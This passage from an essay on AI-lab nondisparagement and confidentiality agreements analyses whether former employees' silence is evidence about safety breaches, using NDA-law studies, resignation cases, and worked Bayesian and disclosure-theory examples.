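| Current employees | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. The exit agreement can't explain this difference, because people signed it only when they left. The current employees had jobs to lose, and probably unvested equity too. The two former employees who withheld their names may still have been bound by the agreement or had other reasons.

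Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to sign the letter by name. He was probably still bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic, as the company released him only after the online discussion that summer. Signing was safer for him because the letter criticised AI companies in general and accused none by name.

That generality drew complaints at once. Platformer found the allegations thin and objected that people who sign such letters fail to connect their broad fears to particular products and decisions. It predicted that readers would take the letter as confirming whatever they already believed about the AI safety movement.

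The signers said "broad confidentiality agreements" limited what they could say. This is plausible, since OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality terms. Outsiders would struggle to test the claim, because a signer could have made it whether they had a damaging document or only a general worry.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the clauses

OpenAI lifted the clauses during an unusually bad month for the company. Ilya Sutskever, Leike and a handful of others who worked on safety had just resigned. VentureBeat described several other controversies, including one over a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI withdrew, apparently to appease the actor Scarlett Johansson. People who have just resigned over a disagreement have more to say than most, and in June 2024 reporters were eager to hear it. Criticism would probably have increased that month even if OpenAI had kept every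 clause.

Later events show that resignations can produce a wave of criticism on their own. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and warned publicly of risks. Coxon's resignation that September set off another burst of criticism. Neither episode followed a release from nondisparagement terms.

Around the time it lifted the clauses, OpenAI also dropped its threat to vested units and gave former employees better access to share sales. Someone who spoke up that summer may have done so because her contract no longer forbade it, because her units seemed safer, or both.

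The company was also hiring rapidly, which eventually produces more former employees. If one in fifty of them criticises the company, 100 former employees will include two critics and 300 will include six, even if nobody has become freer to speak.

A better study would start with a list of everyone who left OpenAI, showing who signed, when the company released them and how much equity they still held. Researchers would collect each person's public statements, and someone who didn't know these details would classify the statements. The researchers could then compare people who had signed with people who hadn't, over the same months.

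For example, suppose that 4 of 200 signers criticise OpenAI in the year before the release and 20 in the year after, a rise from 2% to 10%. Among 50 people who never signed, the number rises from 3 to 6, or from 6% to 12%. The signers' rate rose by eight percentage points, but the non-signers' rate rose by six without any release, so the release might explain only the remaining two points, or four signers. One more critic among the non-signers would have reduced the estimated effect to zero, so it would be hard to draw a firm conclusion even from this study.

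OpenAI knows who signed but has not published a list. An independent researcher could survey former employees anonymously, though those most afraid of the company would probably be the least likely to reply. People with mutual agreements would be another useful comparison group, since OpenAI did not release them from those agreements, but they seem to have been few and unusually senior.

### What happened after three states restricted NDAs

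The best outside evidence is *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), a study of Glassdoor reviews after California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted NDAs. The study counted nondisparagement terms as part of a "broad NDA". The laws took effect in 2019 and 2020, and New Jersey's was the narrowest because it covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. California's law also applied to agreements that workers had already signed, which makes it the closest parallel to OpenAI's release.

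A simple comparison of reviews before and after the laws would have had the same problem as the comparison at OpenAI. The three states passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, including new training rules, and these might have changed workplaces themselves. So the researchers combined three comparisons:

1. They measured how ratings changed in each state once its law took effect.
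2. They checked whether ratings changed more in industries where NDAs were common. About 70% of workers in professional and technical services had one, against 41% in construction.
3. They checked whether the gap between those industries also changed in states that had passed no such law.

If the laws freed people to complain, ratings should have fallen most where the laws applied and NDAs were common. They did in the main analysis, which covered about 3.65 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021. In an industry where 60% of workers had an NDA, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars out of five, or roughly 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common.

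The laws raised the share of reviews mentioning harassment by 22%, from a low base of about 19 in every 1,000 to about 23. Reviewers who gave three stars or fewer became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Sockin and colleagues published a later version in the journal PNAS in 2026, with the slightly larger effects reported earlier.

News coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before the laws took effect, and when the researchers accounted for this, the fall in ratings shrank by a fifth. Publicity therefore explained part of the change, though apparently not most of it. At OpenAI, press reports led directly to the release, so nobody can separate the effects of the two in this way.

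The study has limits even for ordinary workplaces. The researchers knew how common NDAs were in each industry, but not which reviewers had signed one. Sockin and colleagues note that the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so lifting a clause without adding such protection might have less effect. Holstead and colleagues found more negative news coverage after similar laws, but mainly at firms with large workforces and high media visibility. OpenAI was visible in 2024, but its workforce was small for such a well-known company.

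Applying the results to a few hundred AI researchers is even harder, because they can't stay anonymous as easily as Glassdoor reviewers and much of the conduct that worries them is legal.

The small sample is also a problem. An increase of four mentions per 1,000 reviews is easy to detect in millions of reviews, but the same increase among 500 former OpenAI employees would be only two more people.

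Equity might make the true effect larger at OpenAI, because its staff had been warned that they could lose far more than a typical reviewer could. Or it might make the effect smaller, because the company kept some control over their shares after the release.

### Restraints that no release removes

A released employee may still own shares in the company, and so have a financial reason to keep quiet. Todor Markov, who called Altman dishonest in the April 2025 court filing, had much of his life's savings in OpenAI equity. He spoke anyway, so his case shows that the conflict exists but not how often it silences people. The same is true of most documented examples, because people who keep quiet to protect their shares have little reason to say so.

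Unvested equity affects people who still work at the company. In an interview with Mills, Coxon said that after leaving Anthropic he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. Employees who stay still have that incentive, and they lose their unvested shares if the company dismisses them. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI gave current staff a new reason to worry about losing their shares.

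Former employees also think about their next job. The one who later worked at METR wanted to keep the trust of AI companies. Others move straight to a competitor, as Markov did when he joined Anthropic. Such a move may make it easier to criticise the old employer but harder to criticise the new one.

Fear of lawsuits can persist after a particular clause is lifted. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review article, argues that an NDA discourages workers from voicing concerns even if the employer never enforces it. Sockin and colleagues give the example of Pariss Athena, a Black woman who spoke on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. She had forgotten that she signed an NDA as an intern, and she asked the host to remove the episode almost as soon as it came out. Hilton mentioned similar legal worries among former OpenAI staff.

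Loyalty is harder to document. Hilton thought most people are not inclined to disparage a former employer, but no former OpenAI or Anthropic employee seems to have publicly given loyalty as the main reason for staying silent. In posts reproduced in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". That could reflect loyalty, self-interest or ordinary tact. Coxon named nobody, so outsiders can't ask them.

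Finally, some people agree with the company, so releasing them from a nondisparagement clause produces little criticism. Nanda, for example, had little to criticise once Anthropic released him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in posts quoted by Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. By the next evening, his announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Mills.

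#### What he gave up

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, and he left after four. His first shares would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic listed on the stock market. The size of his grant is not public, but Ruth's terms illustrate what leaving early can cost. She earned 1,000 units a year, worth $300 each. If her first units had vested after six months, leaving two months early would have cost her 500 units, worth $150,000.

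Coxon lost the shares because he resigned, and he would have lost them even if he had said nothing. Anthropic did not take back anything he had already earned. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, since he could have waited two months and then said the same things as a shareholder.

His criticism could have put his OpenAI equity at risk. He told Mills that he still held some, and he needed the company's permission to sell it. There is no report that OpenAI has penalised him.

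#### Whether a clause bound him

None of the reports mentions a nondisparagement agreement with either company. OpenAI had removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers well before he left. Anthropic had used them mainly in severance agreements, which people who resign don't usually receive. So he was probably free to give his opinion of both companies.

He almost certainly still had confidentiality duties, and he seems to have respected them. In an interview for Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he was not a whistleblower because he had not revealed company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

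His criticism was therefore general. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. If that is a full account of what he saw, he had no scandal at Anthropic to disclose, and lifting every remaining restraint might have added little to what he said.

#### What one case can show

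Coxon's case shows that a researcher can leave Anthropic, condemn it the same day and be taken seriously without leaking anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Fear of the company had not silenced everyone who still worked there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

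It says much less about how free other employees are. A 27-year-old with no vested Anthropic shares had less to lose than a colleague who had accumulated them for four years, and Anthropic's leaders had partly made his main complaint themselves. Someone who accused the company of falsifying a particular test could not expect the same reception.

Supporters of faster AI development also suspected that his exit was part of a coordinated campaign for regulation. He said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who helped spread his statements. Coordinated publicity would not make his account of his colleagues' fears false, but because he had this support, he is a poor guide to what an employee without it would dare to say.

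Hindustan Times reported that his friends had not thought him especially likely to leave an AI job for ethical reasons, and described him as one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley. The others may disagree with him or be waiting for their shares to vest.

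## Can silence after the releases be read as evidence?

Hundreds of people have left OpenAI, and since May 2024 most of those who had promised not to criticise it have been free to do so. Few have publicly accused it of breaking a particular safety commitment. The rest may have had little to report, or something may still hold them back, but their silence alone doesn't establish either.

In this section, a serious breach means a company secretly breaking a published safety commitment, for example by releasing a model after one week of testing when it had promised four.

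### The reassuring argument

The case for taking comfort from the silence runs like this:

1. Many insiders would know about any serious breach.
2. They are free to speak.
3. Insiders who know about a breach and are free to speak would do so.
4. Few have spoken.
5. So a serious breach is unlikely.

How many people would know about a breach depends on what it is. A company that gave up safety testing could not hide it from its staff, but if managers shortened one test, perhaps a dozen people would know, and some of them would know only part of what happened. The engineer who ran the test for a week might not know that the company had promised four weeks, and the policy officer who wrote the promise might assume that the company had kept it. Out of 500 former employees, very few may know enough to report a given breach.

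OpenAI's release also left former employees only partly free to speak. It ended a ban on criticism but kept their confidentiality duties and the company's control over share sales. Beth Barnes of METR wrote in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that nondisclosure agreements would prohibit any criticism based on what someone had seen inside a company, so a nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. That slightly overstates the restriction, since people can give a general opinion without revealing a secret, but the details needed to establish a breach are nearly always confidential.

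People who are free to speak may still choose not to. Barnes pointed to the informal power of AI companies, which might become less keen to collaborate with a critic on research or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. A researcher with no shares and no contract restricting what they say could still hesitate for those reasons.

The claim that few have spoken is true only of public speech. A former employee who reports a breach to the SEC or to California's Attorney General normally does so in confidence. If the letter about the 2024 SEC complaint had not reached the press, the whistleblowers would have looked like people with nothing to report. American law protects reports to agencies best, so the best-advised insiders have reason to use channels the public can't see.

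### The opposite argument

Someone who distrusts the companies might instead assume that insiders at a company that takes grave risks must have a lot to criticise. Since few have criticised it in any detail, even since the releases, they would conclude that something hidden must still be restraining the insiders.

Until 2024, anyone who suspected that hidden restrictions were keeping former OpenAI employees quiet would have been right, because concealed clauses limited what they could say. But inferring restrictions from silence assumes that insiders have a lot to criticise, which is most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Former employees who are content also stay quiet. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute, because criticism is taken as evidence that the company is bad, and silence as evidence that it is bad and powerful enough to suppress criticism.

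An essay on Read the Sequences examines a mistake of this kind. During the Second World War, Earl Warren, later chief justice of the United States, took the absence of sabotage in California as a sign that a "fifth column" was waiting to attack. According to the essay, hidden saboteurs might delay an attack, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. The absence was therefore evidence against Warren's theory, though only slight evidence.

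People who suspect OpenAI have better grounds than Warren had, since they can point to the leaked agreements and the emails about equity. But those documents are what suggest that insiders are restrained, and the silence adds little to them. The argument also combines two separate claims, that insiders are restrained and that the company has committed a breach. Silence can be weak evidence of restraint and also be evidence against a breach.

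### The likelihood ratio

To say how much silence should change someone's mind, one compares two probabilities. The likelihood ratio is how probable the silence is if there was a breach, divided by how probable it is if there was none. Multiplying it by the odds of a breach before considering the silence gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability of silence if breach ÷ probability of silence if no breach)

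A ratio below 1 counts against a breach, a ratio above 1 counts in favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence either way. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) illustrates the last case with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun but is too small to detect. Astronomers would see no teapot whether or not it existed. The paper contrasts this with a person who says nothing when accused of an affair. A faithful partner would be more likely to deny it, so the silence is some evidence of an affair.

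Young and colleagues then tested how people interpret silence by asking 325 British participants to read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister than when the politician was a junior member with no role in finance. They also drew stronger conclusions when the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street. Their average answers closely matched the predictions of the researchers' mathematical model.

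In that model, silence is revealing because the politician would like to say the reform had worked but is reluctant to lie. A former AI employee may instead be silent because a contract forbids her to tell the truth. The more often this is the reason, the less her silence reveals about what she knows.

### Fifty silent insiders

Suppose 50 people have left Ruth's former company, and all of them would have known about a serious breach. An outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that one occurred. If it did, each of the 50 has a 5% chance of alleging it publicly. If it did not, each still has a 1% chance of alleging one, because people sometimes misunderstand or exaggerate what they saw. Suppose also that none of them alleges a breach.

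If each person decides independently, the chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.95^50 if there was a breach and 0.99^50 if there was not. The table shows this calculation and two variations. A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429.

| | Everyone free and independent | A clause cuts both rates tenfold | 50% chance of a shared restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are silent if there was a breach | 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 | 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.778 | ½ × 0.077 + ½ × 0.605 = 0.341 |
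| Chance that all are silent if there was none | 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 | 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951 | 0.605 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.127 | 0.818 | 0.564 |
| Odds of a breach afterwards | 0.055 | 0.351 | 0.242 |
| Probability of a breach afterwards | about 5% | about 26% | about 19% |

In the first column, the silence of all fifty people is strong evidence, even though each was unlikely to speak either way. One person's silence has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, and would lower the outsider's estimate from 30% to 29%. Fifty silences together lower it to 5%.

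The middle column describes 50 people who have all signed a nondisparagement clause. They rarely speak whether or not there was a breach, so their silence is weak evidence, and the outsider should still put the chance of a breach at about 26%. An outsider who did not know about the clause would use the first column and estimate 5%. The gap between those estimates measures the harm done by concealing the clause, separate from the harm done by the clause itself.

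The last column fits the period after the releases better. The clause is gone, but the outsider sees an even chance that something else deters everyone at once, such as a fear of losing access to share sales. If this restraint exists, people who know of a breach allege one at the same 1% rate as people at a company that has committed none. Given the even chance that it exists, silence lowers the estimate to about 19%, which is only slightly reassuring.

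#### Why more silent people hardly help

The outsider might hope to do better by finding more silent insiders. That works only if they are silent independently of one another.

| Silent insiders who would have known | Probability of a breach if they are independent | Probability with a 50% chance of a shared restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 19% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 18% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 18% |

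Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a blog post about historical sources that fail to mention an event, treats each source's silence as a separate piece of evidence and combines them with the chain rule. Applied to AI insiders, the rule multiplies the chance that the first insider is silent by the chance that the second is silent given that the first was, and so on through the list.

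If there was a breach and the insiders are independent, every probability in that chain is 0.95. If they may instead share a restraint, the first probability is 0.97, halfway between 0.95 and 0.99. Each silence makes a shared restraint more likely, so the later probabilities rise towards 0.99, which is also the chance of silence when there was no breach. The hundredth person's silence is therefore almost equally likely whether or not there was a breach, and it adds almost no evidence.

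If the chance of a shared restraint is 50%, the likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below one half, however many people stay silent. The outsider would learn more by investigating whether the restraint exists. If she found reason to think the chance was only 10%, the silence of the original 50 people would lower her estimate to about 8%. Even the silence of 500 people could not lower it that far if the chance of a restraint were still 50%. A written promise from the company never to exclude critics from share sales could thus be stronger evidence than the silence of hundreds more employees.

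#### What the suspicious reader can conclude

The same example partly supports the opposite argument. After 50 silences, the probability of a shared restraint rises from 50% to about 58%, because universal silence is somewhat more likely if a restraint exists. The probability of a breach still falls, from 30% to 19%, but the probability of what the suspicious reader fears, a breach together with a restraint, rises slightly, from 15% to 17%.

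Silence could point towards a breach only if insiders were less likely to speak when a breach had occurred. This might happen if the company paid off the people who knew. If such payments cut those insiders' rate of speaking out to 0.5%, half the rate at a company with nothing to hide, universal silence would raise the estimated probability of a breach from 30% to about 36%. OpenAI's exit agreement does not fit that pattern, since the company presented it to departing staff as routine. Evidence that a company had demanded stricter terms from the people who ran one disputed test would be more worrying than evidence that it used the same bad terms for nearly everyone.

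#### If one person speaks

In practice, the silence is rarely complete. If one of 50 independent insiders alleges a breach and the others stay silent, the estimate is about 22% instead of 5%. That allegation multiplies the odds by five, which nearly cancels the effect of the others' silence. With two allegations, the estimate rises to about 60%.

These figures depend on the invented rates and give every allegation the same weight, whether it is based on a document or a vague impression. But they do show that a count of silent people can be misleading. Even if 48 out of 50 people stay silent, the two complaints may be far more than one would expect from a company that kept its promises.

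### When withheld news counts as bad news

Economists have a stronger result about silence that at first seems to support the suspicious reader. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie.

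Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best news disclose first, which makes silence look worse for the rest, until everyone except those with the worst news has a reason to speak.

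Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal some but not misreport any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom noted that this result depends on a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

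Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why company managers withhold news that would affect their share price. In one of his explanations, investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has no news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt" and add that it also arises when disclosure is costly.

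Grossman's apple example can show the size of the effect. Suppose that half of all sellers have lost count of their apples, and that buyers can't tell which. If every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples will say nothing, and buyers will treat an unlabelled box as if it held about 41. Silence is still mildly bad news, since the average box holds 50, but a seller with an empty box can now stay silent and receive the price of about 41 apples.

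#### Why a breach is the wrong question for these theorems

Unlike the apple seller, a former employee who says nothing about a breach usually gains little by showing that her old employer kept its promises. The test records that could help her show this are confidential, and no document could prove that no breach occurred anywhere in the company. Outsiders also don't know whether she could have noticed one. So it would be a mistake to apply Milgrom's extreme scepticism to her silence and assume the worst.

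The company itself fits the role of the seller better. It knows how long it tested a model, wants customers and regulators to trust it, and can let outside evaluators check its claims. Some scepticism about OpenAI's reply to the US senators is therefore justified, because the reply did not promise critics access to share sales, though legal caution could also explain the omission.

People may not be sceptical enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders withheld unfavourable information and revealed the rest, and many receivers failed to suspect this unless they had repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' safety reports seldom get such feedback, because the missing results usually stay unpublished.

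### "Are you still bound?"

The theorems fit better if the outsider asks former employees about their contracts instead. A former employee usually knows whether she is free to criticise the company. If she is, she can say so in one sentence, which helps her if her job depends on public trust. Someone who is still bound can't truthfully say the same. Those who are free should therefore say so, and outsiders could presume that those who stay silent are still bound.

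The canaries list of former OpenAI staff relied on the idea that silence can be evidence. One participant in the discussion explained that if two former employees say OpenAI has released them, a third's silence becomes more conspicuous. Another noted that warrant canaries, which inspired the list, work because the US government has far less power to force a company to lie than to forbid it to speak, whereas a private contract might require someone to lie. That participant still thought the list would work, because it was hard to imagine OpenAI successfully suing a person for failing to lie.

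Most of the 500 or so people who never stated their status were probably no longer bound in mid-2024. If unravelling had worked, nearly all of them would still have been bound. But Kelsey Piper's contacts indicated that OpenAI had released most people, and she wrote that the overwhelming majority of those who got the company's email made no immediate public comment.

The prediction failed because its conditions did not hold for ordinary staff. Many had probably never seen the question, and those who had left AI gained nothing by answering it. A truthful answer was also risky for anyone whose release left the secrecy clause in force.

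How much a person's silence reveals depends on how likely she would be to answer if she were free. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a given former employee is still bound, and that bound people never answer. If only 2% of free people would volunteer their status, her silence barely changes the estimate:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 10.2%

Now suppose she evaluates AI models for a government, has received the question directly, and would answer with 80% probability if she were free:

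0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 36%

The canaries post's concern about silence from people in policy and evaluation jobs was thus better supported. Even at 36%, however, the evaluator is more likely than not to be free, and nothing shows that each official the post named had seen the question. An official might also need her agency's permission to comment on a company.

Public criticism of a company doesn't prove that the critic is free of nondisparagement terms. One commenter inferred that Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute was not bound, because he had openly criticised OpenAI's leadership during its 2023 boardroom crisis. Another replied that he might be carefully going as far as he thought he could. Irving settled the question by answering it himself.

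An agency could avoid this guesswork by asking every candidate for an evaluator job about their legal obligations to AI companies. Candidates who refused to answer would not get the job, so those without any obligations would have a strong reason to answer. One commenter similarly proposed that anyone taking an independent leadership post clearly state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations.

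Barnes supported extending the idea to safety commitments through a method she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain statements as "underlined". One might be a promise to pause development at a certain capability until a safeguard was ready. Employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, and the company would display them beside the statement. If staff trusted the anonymity, they could object with little risk, so an underlined promise with no caveats would be much better evidence than an ordinary promise that nobody has publicly contradicted.

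### The missing accounts

Outsiders also can't treat the accounts of those who did speak as a random sample of what former employees know, because the restraints affect which accounts come out as well as how many.

Philosophers of science call this an observation selection effect. In one of Sober's examples, a net with wide holes brings up only large fish, so the catch is weak evidence of how many small ones are in the lake, and catching more fish with the same net doesn't help.

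Suppose 200 people have left an AI company, 120 with a favourable view of its safety work and 80 with a critical one. While a nondisparagement clause is in force, 10% of the satisfied people and 2.5% of the critics write about the company. Outsiders read 12 favourable accounts and two critical ones, so 14% of the accounts are critical, although 40% of the former employees are. If the company lifts the clause and 15% of the critics then write, outsiders read 12 favourable accounts and 12 critical ones. Half of the accounts are now critical, which overstates the share of critics among the former employees.

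Lifting a clause doesn't necessarily make the published accounts representative. It removes a restraint on critics, but satisfied people may have less reason to write, and reporters may be less interested in them.

Confidentiality duties act as a different filter, one that removes detail from criticism. Suppose that 90% of critics with damaging evidence leave it out and criticize only in general terms, as critics without evidence must. Critics with evidence are then 0.9 times as likely to make a general criticism as critics without it, so outsiders who read one learn almost nothing about whether its author has evidence. This weakens both Platformer's complaint that the allegations in the June 2024 open letter were thin and any assumption that the signers were withholding something worse.

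Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that whether an account is missing depends partly on what it would have said. Nobody can correct for this by studying the published accounts alone. An outsider needs evidence that isn't filtered in the same way, which could come from anonymous surveys, witnesses who have to answer questions under oath, or records that an agency obtains by subpoena.

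### How to read five kinds of case

The table shows how much one person's behaviour should change the outsider's 30% estimate of a serious breach, assuming that the person would have known about it. It uses the invented rates from the example of the 50 insiders, plus the assumption that a free insider voices general criticism with 12% probability if there was a breach and 10% if there was not.

| The former employee | Estimate afterwards | Weight as evidence |
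|---|---|---|
| Bound and silent | Just under 30% | Almost none |
| Status unknown, silent | Between 29% and 30% | Very little |
| Released and silent | About 29% | A little, against a breach |
| Released, critical in general terms | About 34% | A little, in favour |
| Released, makes a specific allegation | About 68% before anyone checks it | Strong, and open to testing |

Someone who is *bound and silent* should not affect the estimate. If Ilya Sutskever was still bound by a mutual agreement, as Piper wrote, his public restraint about OpenAI is not evidence that he approved of the company or was hiding something.

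When it is unclear whether a person is bound, finding out is usually more useful than interpreting her silence. If she declines to answer a direct question about her contract, her refusal is some evidence about the contract but very little about the company's safety record.

A *released and silent* employee offers slight reassurance if she worked close enough to the tests to have noticed a problem. Her silence is more reassuring if she has sold her equity, works outside the industry and has criticised other companies, because each makes it less likely that something that restrains other former employees is also keeping her quiet. Silence from many such people who worked on different teams and have since joined different employers would be better evidence than silence from the same number of friends who all still hold equity.

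A *released critic who speaks in general terms* shows that at least one informed person distrusts the company. That may be a good reason to look more closely, but it does not identify a breach. For example, treating Jacob Coxon's warning as a coded report of a breach at Anthropic would ignore his statement that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

When a released critic makes a specific allegation, outsiders have something to check, and her motives and contracts matter much less. Jacob Hilton and Barnes did this for their exit agreements. A similar allegation about a safety test would include the name of the model, the dates, and the promise the company allegedly broke. If records confirmed the allegation, the silence of 49 colleagues would no longer matter as evidence. Outsiders could also rule out that breach if the records refuted it, which they could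 not do from silence alone.
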